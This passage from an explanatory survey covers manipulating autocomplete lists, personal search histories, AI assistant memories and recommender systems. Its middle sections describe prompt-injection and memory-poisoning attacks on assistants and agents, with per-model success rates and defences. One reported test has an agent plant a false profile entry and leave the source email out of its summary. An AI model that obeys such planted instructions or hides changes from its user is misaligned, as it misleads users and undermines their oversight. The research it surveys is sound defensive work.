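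The study's ranking of subjects is doubtful too. Wang and colleagues name lending as the worst-hit category, at 4.13%, followed by home services at 2.47% and pharmaceuticals at 2.09%. But the counts of examined and flagged suggestions in the same table give rates between 4.0% and 4.6% for all ten categories, which would make them almost equal and each several times higher than the overall rate. The percentages may have a different basis, since the text describes them as shares of prefixes, but Wang and colleagues do not explain how the two sets of figures fit together.

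Lending provides a clear example of the motive. The detector flagged suggestions for 536 prefixes related to payday loans, which are small, short-term loans that usually carry very high interest. Google had banned advertisements for these loans, but a lender could still show its web address to people looking for a loan by getting it into the suggestions.

Other promotions were more harmful. Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the flagged cases were what they call underground advertising, which promotes content such as gambling and malware. In one campaign of 245 suggestions, most of the top search results led to websites that tried to make visitors download malware.

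### How long the suggestions stayed

Flagged suggestions stayed on Google's lists for an average of 34 days, and 39.3% of them lasted more than 30 days. Legitimate suggestions stayed for an average of 63 days.

Both averages are probably too low. The collection lasted only three months, so no recorded lifetime could be much longer than 90 days. A suggestion that was already on the list on the first day, or still there on the last, lasted longer than the researchers could observe. This shortens the recorded lifetimes of long-lived suggestions most, so the real gap between the two groups may have been wider than 29 days.

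These lifetimes do not measure persistence, because a client who pays for three months may be paying for searches throughout that time. If a suggestion disappears after 34 days, the client may have stopped paying, Google may have removed it, or more popular queries may have overtaken it. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these causes from outside.

### Later figures from South Korea

No later study in English seems to measure manipulated suggestions on this scale. Wang and colleagues' evidence on Chinese platforms comes mainly from sellers. It shows that companies offered to manipulate suggestions on Baidu and Taobao, but the researchers did not measure what share of suggestions on either platform was manipulated.

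The more recent figures come from South Korea, where prosecutors in Seoul announced charges in January 2020 against four people over a scheme that used 210,000 hacked computers in about 3,000 gaming cafés. Lee's *210,000 PCs in Nationwide PC Bangs Hacked* reports the prosecutors' account. One of the accused ran a company that supplied management software to the cafés, and the group had hidden malicious functions in that software. Over about a year, the group used the computers to manipulate search terms 160 million times. It got 45,000 phrases into autocomplete lists and 94,000 into lists of related searches, and earned 400 million won (roughly $340,000). Lee's *Gang Sentenced to Probation in First Trial for Implanting Malware* reports that a court later gave the heads of the software company and a marketing company prison terms with probation.

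Dividing the totals gives about 1,150 manipulations and 2,900 won (around $2.50) for each phrase that got onto a list. The first figure is not the number needed to get a phrase listed, because some of the searches must have gone to phrases that failed or to keeping successful ones in place. Spread evenly over the year, 160 million manipulations would be only about two a day for each computer, no more than an ordinary user might search, so each computer in effect served as a fake account.

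The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, reviews the suggestions that the search portal Naver removes. According to KISO's *네이버 ‘노출제외 검색어’에 대한 검증보고서* (2025), Naver removed 43 autocomplete suggestions for "abuse" in 2022, 811 in 2023 and 88,868 in 2024. Removals of related searches for the same reason rose from 179 in 2023 (KISO, *4차 검색어 검증보고서*, 2024) to 2,198 in 2024.

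Most of the abuse here is promotional. About half of the cases among related searches advertised local services such as eyebrow tattooing, waxing and house moving, typically by adding a business's name to the service and the town. Another 40% concerned social-media marketing, such as the sale of Instagram followers. KISO warns that people may assume a business is popular and good because its name appears among the suggestions.

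Removals rose from 811 to 88,868, but manipulation may not have grown at the same rate, because Naver made every removal in response to a report and none as a result of its own checks. Monthly removals rose from 849 in January 2024 to 16,329 in July, then fell to 917 in November. Manipulators may have been unusually active that summer, but a few people reporting suggestions in bulk could have produced the same pattern. Tens of thousands of suggestions that Naver classed as abuse had reached its autocomplete lists, but the figures don't show how many others remained there.

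### Suspected incidents

Users sometimes notice a disturbing suggestion and conclude that someone planted it. One of the best-known cases occurred on YouTube in November 2017, when typing "how to have" brought up suggestions about having sex with children. BuzzFeed News got the same result on several devices in private browsing windows, so the suggestions did not come from one person's search history. YouTube removed the suggestions soon after people reported them and said it was investigating the cause.

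Suspicion of a campaign began with the spelling of the suggestions, which had an asterisk in place of the "e" in "sex". BuzzFeed News quoted an unnamed source familiar with YouTube's algorithms who considered this consistent with coordination. BuzzFeed News itself wrote only that trolls could "theoretically" have repeated the search often enough to make it look popular. NPR's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids* (2017) called this the "likely" cause, although NPR had received no explanation from Google, which owns YouTube. BBC's *YouTube investigates 'disturbing' autofill results* more carefully noted that YouTube had not yet explained why the phrase had appeared.

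The spelling is weak evidence of a campaign, though a campaign is possible. YouTube's filters might have blocked the ordinary spelling and missed the one with an asterisk, whoever typed it. People also use asterisks in words they are reluctant to write out. Once screenshots circulated, curious users probably repeated the search, which could have kept the suggestion on the list without any coordination.

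Google has acknowledged that its filters fail in this way. In April 2018, Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, said that Google showed many billions of predictions a day and that some inappropriate ones got through. The Outline quoted his statement in a report on another set of offensive YouTube suggestions. Sullivan was referring to Google Search, which is technically separate from YouTube's search, but the same could have happened on YouTube if enough unconnected people had typed the phrase and the filter had missed it.

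## Changing what one person is shown

Search engines, shops and AI assistants adapt what they show to each person's history, and one person's history is much easier to change than a shared query log. In the earlier example, a new phrase needed 401 searches to enter the shared list for a rare prefix. Suppose Anna has searched for "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café" twice. The next time she types "best coffee", that phrase may be the first suggestion, because search engines usually place suggestions from a person's own history above general ones. Her two searches compete only with her other searches, however many people search for something else.

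Only Anna sees the change, though, and the café's owner can't type on her computer. To reach a thousand customers this way, the owner would have to get entries into a thousand separate histories. In the 2010s, security researchers showed that a web page could add such entries to its visitors' histories.

### Requests from a visitor's browser

When someone opens a web page, the browser often also fetches material from other sites, such as a picture or a map. Browsers used to attach the person's cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning user, to nearly all of these requests. If a page made Anna's browser send a search to Google while she was logged in, Google recorded it as her search. She didn't have to click on anything and probably wouldn't have noticed. Security researchers call this kind of attack cross-site request forgery.

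In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues used it against YouTube, Google's search results and Amazon. At the time, two of the 20 to 40 videos listed beside a playing YouTube video depended on the viewer's history. The researchers chose 25 videos to promote from each of 100 popular channels. They then made new accounts appear to have watched other videos that YouTube already associated with the promoted ones. For every channel, promoted videos appeared beside all 114 test videos.

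New accounts have no history besides the false entries, so the researchers also recruited 22 people with long watch histories and promoted a channel that was only moderately popular. Each person watched three videos of their choice, and 14 of the 22 (64%) saw a promoted video beside all three. Longer histories seemed to give some protection, but the attack still worked nearly 80% of the time on one account with almost 3,500 past viewings.

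On Google, the researchers tried to change the order of the search results, not the autocomplete list. In the short-term version, they added one to three searches related to the page they wanted to promote. This raised the ranking of 44% of the pages already among the first ten results and moved 28% of those on the second or third page of results to the first. The effect lasted for ten minutes or four further searches, whichever came first.

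To make the effect last longer, the researchers added 25 searches and counted a success only if the page kept its better position after 20 unrelated searches. The success rates were much lower, at 17% for pages that started among the first ten results and under 1% for the others. These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried 25 random sets of search terms for each page and kept the most effective. Of the attacks that worked on an empty account, 97% of the short-term ones and 78% of the lasting ones also worked on the accounts of ten volunteers with long search histories.

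Amazon needed the least input. Its homepage had one list based on the customer's latest search and four based on recently viewed products, so a single false search or product view could be enough. When the chosen product was a best-seller, this put it on the homepage about 78% of the time. Less popular products were harder to promote, probably because Amazon had fewer purchases linking them to other products. Amazon kept this history in the browser, so the customer didn't have to be logged in. However, the customer's next genuine search would replace a false one.

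### Planted autocomplete suggestions

In 2016, two security researchers applied the same method to autocomplete. Their page made a logged-in visitor's browser search for 14 chosen terms. After one request for each term, Yahoo and Bing offered all 14 as suggestions. Google left some out, so the researchers repeated the test on ten active Google accounts. The terms appeared in 95% of cases after two requests, and in every case after three. An attacker could control the first suggestion for almost anything the person typed by planting phrases for many prefixes.

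A manipulator gains little by changing the list if people ignore it. The researchers tested whether people do, using their own search page with added suggestions so that they did not have to tamper with anyone's account. They asked 95 students to search for whatever they liked for five minutes. Some students received suggestions containing an invented slogan, "America likes Doritos". All the students then answered a multiple-choice question about what America likes. About a third of those who had received the slogan chose Doritos, a far higher share than in the other group.

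In another test, 100 people had to find a bank's website. Half of them got a planted suggestion that looked almost the same as an ordinary one. Of this half, 26% chose the suggestion and 20% went on to click a link to a fake bank site. The other half got suggestions that looked odd, and only two people chose them.

A planted suggestion can also give other people a false impression of the user. The researchers had 21 people run searches on a laptop that supposedly belonged to an absent colleague, and its suggestions implied that the colleague had searched for sexual material involving children. Fourteen participants said they had noticed, five of them only when asked directly. Two wrote to the professor in charge to demand action. There was no control group, and most participants in all three experiments were students, so the percentages may not apply to the wider public.

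### What browsers and sites have changed

For autocomplete, the attack required the person to visit the attacker's page while logged in to the search engine in the same browser. Both conditions were fairly easy to meet. Many people stay logged in to Google all day.

Browsers have since made the attack harder. In 2020, Chrome began withholding cookies from most background requests between sites, unless the site that set the cookie asks for an exception. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies that year, and Firefox later began keeping a separate set of cookies for each site a person visits. If Anna's cookie is missing, Google receives a search from an unknown visitor and has no reason to add it to her history. The success rates from 2013 and 2016 are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work now.

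Search engines could prevent this themselves by leaving searches that come from other sites out of a person's history, or by requiring a secret code that only their own pages can supply. Xing and colleagues point out a drawback for the companies, which often want to learn from what people do elsewhere on the web. The 2016 researchers told all the affected companies about their findings. Yahoo fixed a related flaw that had let a planted suggestion run code in the browser, but some operators were reluctant to fix the underlying problem.

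Despite the browser rules, a link can carry someone else's words into Anna's account, which matters for newer products. When she clicks a link that opens another site, the browser normally sends her cookies because she is visiting that site herself.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember

Many AI assistants with memory accept links that open a new chat with a message already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using such links to promote themselves, usually behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The message contains the request for a page summary that the reader expects, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

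If the Harbour Café had such a button on its blog, Anna might click it in March to save herself some reading. In June, she could ask the assistant where to take a visiting friend for coffee and get the café as the answer, without realizing that her click had influenced it. The café would have needed only one click from her rather than repeated input.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The links led to several assistants. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website.

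Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the request, or whether a saved request changed a later recommendation or purchase. It demonstrated the technique with an invented website, which appeared in an assistant's saved memories. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also invented. The sample came from email, so the 31 companies may be a small fraction of those with such buttons on their websites.

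Researchers had considered the risk before companies began to exploit it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how an outsider might plant an instruction in Google Gemini's long-term memory to always speak well of a particular crowdfunding project. The paper does not test this, because an earlier blog post had shown that Gemini's memory could carry disinformation into later chats.

### How often planted memories work

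A planted memory works only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later conversation and lets it influence the reply. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step separately. The researchers added hidden requests to documents that a user asked the assistant to process, such as news articles and legal filings. The requests were meant to plant false memories, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink.

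The table shows their results for memories meant to change what an assistant says, when the later question was on a related subject. The last column counts only conversations in which the assistant had the false memory in its context.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Reply reflected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
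| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false memories least often, but it followed saved ones more often than either GPT model did. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model. When the memory was meant to make the assistant take an action, such as handling a file in a certain way, the range was 3% to 66%.

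The assistants retrieved the planted memory much less often when the later question was unrelated to it, only 3% to 8% of the time. Anna's assistant would be likely to recall the café when she asked about coffee, but not when she asked about her tax return.

These rates are for hidden text that another AI model had improved over many rounds of trial and error. With a simpler method, which put the request in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved the memory in only 4.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 79%. The marketing prompts that Microsoft found look much closer to the simple method, but they arrive as if the user had typed them, which may make an assistant more likely to follow them. Nobody seems to have measured which of these two differences has the larger effect.

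Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers used only examples that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that real products are vulnerable but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

A planted opinion has more influence when the model has no strong leaning of its own. In one test, *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) planted opinions through social media comments. The attack succeeded every time when the planted opinion matched the model's existing leaning, but only 28% of the time when the two conflicted. The choice of a café is a matter of taste, so a planted preference would meet little resistance.

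### Why the results differ

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep part of their memory in text files that the user can read and edit. In early trials for *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found that outside content did not easily make these agents rewrite such files, so they added the false entries themselves. One entry told the agent to recommend an American Express card whenever the user asked about money. GPT-5.5 did so in all ten trials, GPT-5.2 in four, Claude Haiku 4.5 in one and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

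The test used only ten trials per model, and the entry was fairly easy to recognise as false because another file told the agent to stay neutral between brands. Opus noticed the contradiction, warned the user and ignored the rule. But when the researchers ran several sessions in a row, Opus left the rule in the file nine times out of ten and suggested that the user delete it. A user who didn't delete the rule and later switched to a more compliant model could still receive the recommendation.

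Attempts at promotion can backfire. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave several models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, one of which contained a hidden instruction to favour a little-known product. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of trials in which the product made the top two rose from 17% to 40%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 54% to 8%. The models did not save the documents to memory, so a remembered instruction might have a different effect. If remembered instructions also lowered a product's ranking, a company's "Summarize with AI" button could hurt the company with some assistants, and a dishonest rival could plant an instruction favouring the company in order to harm it.

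Genuine memories can also keep false ones from being used. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for hospital records whose memory all the staff shared. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make it return one patient's data when somebody asked about another. On GPT-4o-mini, this worked in 62% of attempts when the memory started empty, but in less than 7% when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question. Doubling the number of false entries from two to four made no significant difference, because the system looked for entries worded like the new question, and the genuine ones matched better.

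The experiment involved a single pair of patients and one question, so the exact rates mean little. *Hidden in Memory* also mixed false memories with harmless ones, yet the assistants retrieved the false ones at least 90% of the time when the subject was related. The harmless memories in that paper may have been less relevant to the question. If so, Anna would be somewhat protected if she had told her assistant about cafés she likes, but not by a long record of chats about gardening.

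### Filters, labels and memory controls

Microsoft says it protects its own assistant, Copilot, by filtering prompts that match known attacks, separating the user's instructions from outside content, monitoring for new patterns, and letting users see and delete what Copilot has saved. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported earlier, but it gives no success rates from before or after the changes.

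Pulipaka and colleagues tested defences similar to the separation of content. Instructing GPT-5.5 not to save memories from outside documents hardly helped, as it still saved 94.6% of them. Marking the document as untrusted and adding a strict reminder reduced this to 4.6%. DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 78.8% with the same marking, so developers can't assume that a defence that works for one model will work for another. An instruction refined by automated testing did better on most models, and cut the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%. When the researchers let the attack adapt to that defence, the rate rose to 64.6%.

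Separation probably does less against the links that Microsoft found, because the request to remember a company arrives in the box where the user types, not in an outside document. A filter could look for such requests in messages that come from a link, or the assistant could ask the user to confirm before it saves anything from one. Confirmation would still let people save a favourite source if they want to.

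The ability to view and delete memories helps only people who think to look, and an agent may give its user no reason to. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to summarise four unread emails. One of them, disguised as a note from the user, led the agent to write a false entry into the user's profile. The agent then left that email out of its summary, and the chat window showed no sign of the change.

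Even a user who checks may not recognise a false memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. An agent that saves this will later send messages meant for the colleague to the attacker, yet the entry looks like any other contact detail. "Prefers the Harbour Café" would look just as ordinary in Anna's list. Deleting the entry may not be enough if the assistant also draws on past chats, because one of them would still contain the original request.

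## Repeated views, ratings and playlists in recommender systems

Unlike a false entry in Anna's history, which affects only her, a false link between two items in a recommender can affect everyone who looks at either item.

### How a site links two items

When someone views two items in one visit, a site can record a joint view, also called a co-visitation. Lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" probably depend on these records. Joint views alone would favour popular items, since a page that everybody visits shares visitors with almost every other page. Sites therefore divide the count by a measure of popularity, for example:

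score = joint views of A and B ÷ √(views of A × views of B)

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) attributes this formula to Amazon and a version without the square root to YouTube, based on papers from the two companies.

Suppose a travel site lists five related pages beside its page on Millbrook's lighthouse museum, which has 10,000 views. The fifth-placed page, for an aquarium, has 2,500 views and 500 joint views with the museum page, so its score is 500 ÷ √(10,000 × 2,500), or 0.1. The Harbour Café's page has 100 views and the Grand Hotel's has 40,000, but neither has any joint views with the museum page yet.

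Each false joint visit adds one joint view and one view to each of the two pages. The café needs 162 such visits to overtake the aquarium, and the hotel needs 2,051. The added museum views lower every score on the museum's list by the same proportion, so they don't affect the order.

Without the square root, the café needs only 26 visits and the hotel 10,001. Under that rule, a page with no previous views could overtake the aquarium with a single joint visit. YouTube dealt with this by excluding videos below a minimum number of views. If the travel site's minimum were 500, the café would need 400 more views, but false visits would count towards the minimum.

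### False visits on five services

Yang and colleagues tested this weakness on live websites. For three weeks, one computer repeatedly opened pairs of pages in the same browsing session. On each service, the researchers tried to promote 20 randomly chosen items and to remove 20 others from the lists where they appeared.

| Service | False joint visits per 12 hours | Places in the list | Average result for a promoted item |
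|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2,400 | 9 | Appeared beside more than 200 videos |
| eBay | 2,400 | 5 | Appeared beside some products, with a lower success rate than on YouTube |
| Amazon | 3,000 | 4 | Appeared beside some products that sold rarely |
| Yelp | 3,000 | 3 | Appeared beside more than 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | Not reported | Not reported | Appeared beside about 15 more profiles |

The changes took one or two days to appear. On YouTube, more than half of the attempts to attach one video to another succeeded. The 200 or so videos beside each promoted one had over 600,000 views between them, or about 3,000 each. These past views only roughly indicate how many people would later see the promoted video, and the researchers did not measure clicks on it. They avoided very popular videos, which would have needed more visits than their computer could make.

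At its limit of 2,400 visits per 12 hours, the YouTube test used about 100,000 visits in three weeks. The paper does not make clear whether the limit applied to each video or to all of them together, so the number of visits needed for one successful link is uncertain.

eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers opened ten accounts there. Amazon based a product's list on views if the product had fewer than about five recent purchases, and on purchases if it had more. The researchers did not try to change the purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products. Yelp linked only restaurants in the same city, and some entries in its lists never moved, perhaps because a business had paid for the position.

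Pushing an item off a list took more visits than promoting one. Outsiders cannot delete genuine joint views, so the researchers had to raise several lower-ranked items above the one they wanted to remove. A rival of the Harbour Café could push it off a list this way without visiting the café's page.

A site can make such attacks harder by limiting how many joint views one account can add to a pair of items. A manipulator would then need many fake accounts, just as they would against an autocomplete list that counts distinct users. Yang and colleagues also suggest showing a range instead of an exact view count, because the exact count helps an outsider choose which items to target. In a simulation with 100,000 items, ranges of 2,000 views reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

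These live tests are nearly ten years old. By then, Google researchers had described a deep-learning system for YouTube's personal recommendations, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether false visits would work against it.

### Fake ratings and the ratings around them

Some recommenders learn from ratings instead of views. A common method, matrix factorization, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called hidden features. Training adjusts these numbers until they fit the known ratings. Nobody decides what a feature means, though one might turn out to track a taste for quiet places. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's number in the same position and adds the results.

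Suppose there are two features. Anna's numbers are 2 and 0.5, and the Harbour Café's are 0.5 and 1. Her predicted rating for the café is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.5 stars, so the site doesn't recommend it to her. The owner then opens fake accounts and gives the café five stars from each one.

If those accounts rate other places much as Anna does, training gives them numbers like hers. It then adjusts the café's numbers, perhaps to 2.2 and 1.2, so that they predict five stars for the fake accounts. Anna's prediction rises to five stars as well. But if the accounts rate other places like someone with quite different tastes, whose numbers are 0.5 and 2, training might move the café's numbers to 0.4 and 2.4. These also predict five stars for the fake accounts, but only two for Anna. Her prediction differs between the two cases only because the accounts rated other places differently, since the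 owner gave the café the same rating in both. In practice, genuine ratings of the café would limit how far its numbers moved, so the owner would need more accounts if the café already had many reviews.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that early attacks chose the accompanying ratings by simple rules. The fake accounts gave random ratings, gave each item its average rating, or also rated very popular items to overlap with many real users. A defender who knows these fixed patterns can easily recognise them.

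Newer attacks treat the choice of fake ratings as an optimisation problem with two alternating levels. The inner level trains a recommender on the genuine and fake ratings together, and the outer level changes the fake ratings to bring the result closer to the attacker's goal. An attacker who cannot see the real recommender has to use a substitute, and how well the fake ratings work depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real system. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describe attacks of this kind on particular types of system.

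### How large a group has to be

Real customers can also coordinate openly, without fake accounts. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large such a group must be to succeed. Their main case is a classifier, a program that assigns labels, rather than a recommender. For example, a website for freelancers might label each résumé with the person's skills. Group members add the same unusual mark to their résumés and attach the label they want, hoping the classifier will learn to give that label to any résumé with the mark.

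If the classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ

- α (alpha) is the group's share of all the people who supply data.
- S(α) is the group's success rate, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen person who adds the mark gets the desired label.
- ξ (xi) is how common the mark is in ordinary data, as a share of all résumés.

If the group makes up 0.1% of the freelancers and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the mark, the bound is 1 − 999 × 0.0001, so the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the mark, the guaranteed success rate falls almost to zero. To guarantee a 90% success rate, the group has to be about nine or ten times as common as the mark. The group competes only with the ordinary résumés that contain the mark, much as a planted search suggestion competes only with queries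 that share its prefix.

A real classifier is not perfect, and some labels are easier to obtain than others. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of imperfect classifiers in August 2024, and Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the general bound:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Here ε (epsilon) measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one, and must be below one half. Δ (delta) measures the competition from other labels. For ordinary résumés with the mark, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the label the group wants. With ε at 0 and Δ at 1, the formula is the same as the simple one. With ε at 0.05 and Δ at 0.5, the guaranteed minimum success rate in the first example rises from 90% to 94%, because the weaker competition more than makes up for the imperfect classifier.

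Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs. Members who could change both the text and the label had almost perfect success with fewer than a hundred altered résumés, while those who could change only the text needed a few hundred. The researchers trained their own models on stored data, so the results don't show what would happen on the platform itself.

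The theory assumes that all members follow the instructions. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé test with members who used the wrong mark or put it in the wrong place. In some cases, enough mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. An organiser might therefore gain more by giving clearer instructions than by recruiting more people.

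*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studied a training method meant to protect individuals' privacy by limiting how much each person's data can change the model in any one step and adding random noise. In experiments on several stored datasets, the method also made groups less successful, though a larger group could partly overcome this.

### One song in a few hundred playlists

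*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes how fans can promote a little-known artist on a music streaming service. Each fan adds one song by the artist to a playlist they already own. The service trains a model on everyone's playlists to suggest the next song, and the fans hope it will suggest the artist's song to other listeners.

The researchers used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to its users. They trained it on 980,000 playlists that Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017, and tested it on 10,000 others. The experiment took place offline, so no listener on either service received a changed recommendation.

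The measure of success was amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists to which the group added it. An amplification of 1 means the song appears in recommendations as often as in the training data.

The song's position made a large difference. For small groups, the best method placed the song after one that appeared in few playlists, so the data contained few other examples of what came next. The last column of the table shows the group's share multiplied by its amplification.

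| Group's share of playlists | Amplification, random position | Amplification, chosen position | Test playlists that got the song, chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Amplification fell as the group grew, although total recommendations still rose. The highest amplification was 25, 40 times that of an ordinary song with the same number of appearances. The paper gives the size of the group behind that result as as few as 60 playlists in one place and 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists, in another.

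The figures in the table assume that the fans know how often every song appears in the training data. With estimates based on public streaming counts, a group of 0.1% reached only about half of the possible amplification, while a group of 1% reached over 85%. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner calculate, only as an illustration, that an amplification of 25 could turn $40 of royalties into $1,000. The calculation assumes that people play the song in proportion to how often the model recommends it, which an offline test cannot check.

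The promotion did little harm to other listeners. Even with groups above 3%, fewer than 15% of the recommendations of the promoted song displaced a song that suited the listener. The lost recommendations were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, so no single artist suffered much.

### Manipulation or bargaining

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, the people who supply the data have legitimate interests that differ from the company's, and they may share their data to serve those interests. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner add that the fans they describe use their own playlists and change only one entry in each. Both papers nevertheless describe coordinated input meant to change a system's output, which counts as data poisoning.

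The case for calling it bargaining is strongest when the group makes a demand. In the public pressure that Vincent and colleagues propose, a threat can be enough. Delivery drivers, for example, could announce that they will distort a platform's data until their pay rises. Fans who quietly place a song in their playlists ask the company for nothing and try to change its recommendations themselves. Their action may still be fair, but it needs a different justification.

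Promoting a song this way also affects people outside the dispute. Listeners who are recommended the song may assume that people with similar tastes chose it freely, and the artists whose songs it displaces never agreed to take part. The losses in the playlist experiment were small, so this is less serious when only one group does it, but nobody has tested what happens when hundreds of fan clubs do the same. The theory in *Sync or Sink* suggests that groups with conflicting aims can reduce each other's success.

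To judge a particular case, it seems more useful to know whether each account belongs to a separate person, and whether the input is true of that person, than to know the group's motive. Thirty regulars of the Harbour Café who agree to post honest ratings in the same week meet both conditions, while an owner with thirty fake accounts meets neither. A fan who likes the song but follows instructions to put it in an odd place in a playlist falls somewhere in between.

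Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person who controls many playlists could use the same method alone, and that famous artists could use it to increase their lead. Famous artists have more fans to recruit, so the method might help them more than the newcomers it was designed for.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders describe a person's history in words and use a language model to predict what that person will want next. Their recommendations can depend on an item's title and description as well as on clicks, so a seller could try to promote a product by rewriting its text to resemble that of popular products. In one such attack, the new text works as soon as the model processes it, without any retraining. This is more like publishing a persuasive web page than repeating input, and ordinary users can't do it because they can't edit the product's description.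 False histories from fake accounts still have to enter the training data before they can affect recommendations.

In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined changes to a product's text with false user histories. They argue that earlier attacks assumed too much, since a real attacker would not know the model or the instructions the company gives it. Rewritten descriptions could also be misleading enough for customers or moderators to notice. In their test, the attacker can see part of the public record of purchases and reviews, open a few fake accounts and request a limited number of recommendations. The attacker uses this access to build an imitation of the recommender, which helps them choose small changes to the product's text and plausible histories for the fake accounts.

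The combined attack increased the exposure of unpopular products more than earlier methods did. The tests used recorded datasets rather than a working shop, where one of the attack's assumptions would be harder to meet. The imitation system learns from the recommendations that the real system produces for histories the attacker has altered, but a shop normally bases its recommendations on what an account has actually done. An attacker might have to build up a separate account for each altered history, which would take time and leave evidence the shop could find.

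### A guarantee against fake users

Most defences either remove suspicious accounts or make training less sensitive to them, and attackers can adapt to both. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Suppose a site recommends ten items to Anna. For a given maximum number of fake users, PORE calculates the minimum number of those ten items that will still be recommended to her. The guarantee holds whatever ratings the fake users give, even if the attacker knows all the genuine ratings and how the system works.

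One defense trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and combines their votes into the final list. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none, and the recommenders trained on those samples vote exactly as they would have without an attack. An item with a large enough lead in the votes therefore stays on the list despite the attack.

In the smallest dataset, each sample contained 200 of 943 users. One added fake user would appear in about 21% of such samples, and at least one of five would appear in about 70%. If each sample contained only 50 users, at least one of the five would appear in about 24%. Smaller samples protect better against many fake users, but each recommender has less data to learn from. If fake users make up a large share of the total, r can fall to zero.

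PORE's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. It trained 100,000 recommenders by default, while an ordinary system trains one. For the largest dataset, with about 10 million ratings, the researchers trained only 1,000 because each took longer to train. Using fewer recommenders makes the estimate of the votes less precise, which weakens the guarantee.

Accuracy fell only slightly when there was no attack. The table shows the percentage of the ten recommended films that the user had rated and the researchers had kept out of the training data.

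| Dataset and basic method | One ordinary recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ratings, item similarity | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 ratings, learned ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 1 million ratings, item similarity | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 1 million ratings, learned ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

Jia and colleagues used larger samples for this comparison than in most of their tests of the guarantee, though they report similar accuracy with other sample sizes. All the data came from MovieLens, a research dataset of film ratings, so these results, too, come only from offline tests.

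PORE's guarantee covers new fake accounts but not real users who change their existing ratings, as a group of fans might. It also applies only to attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how many people an attacker could reach with one chosen item. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of Anna's ten recommendations will stay the same, the tenth could still become the Harbour Café.

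## Phone keyboards that learn from many users without collecting their text

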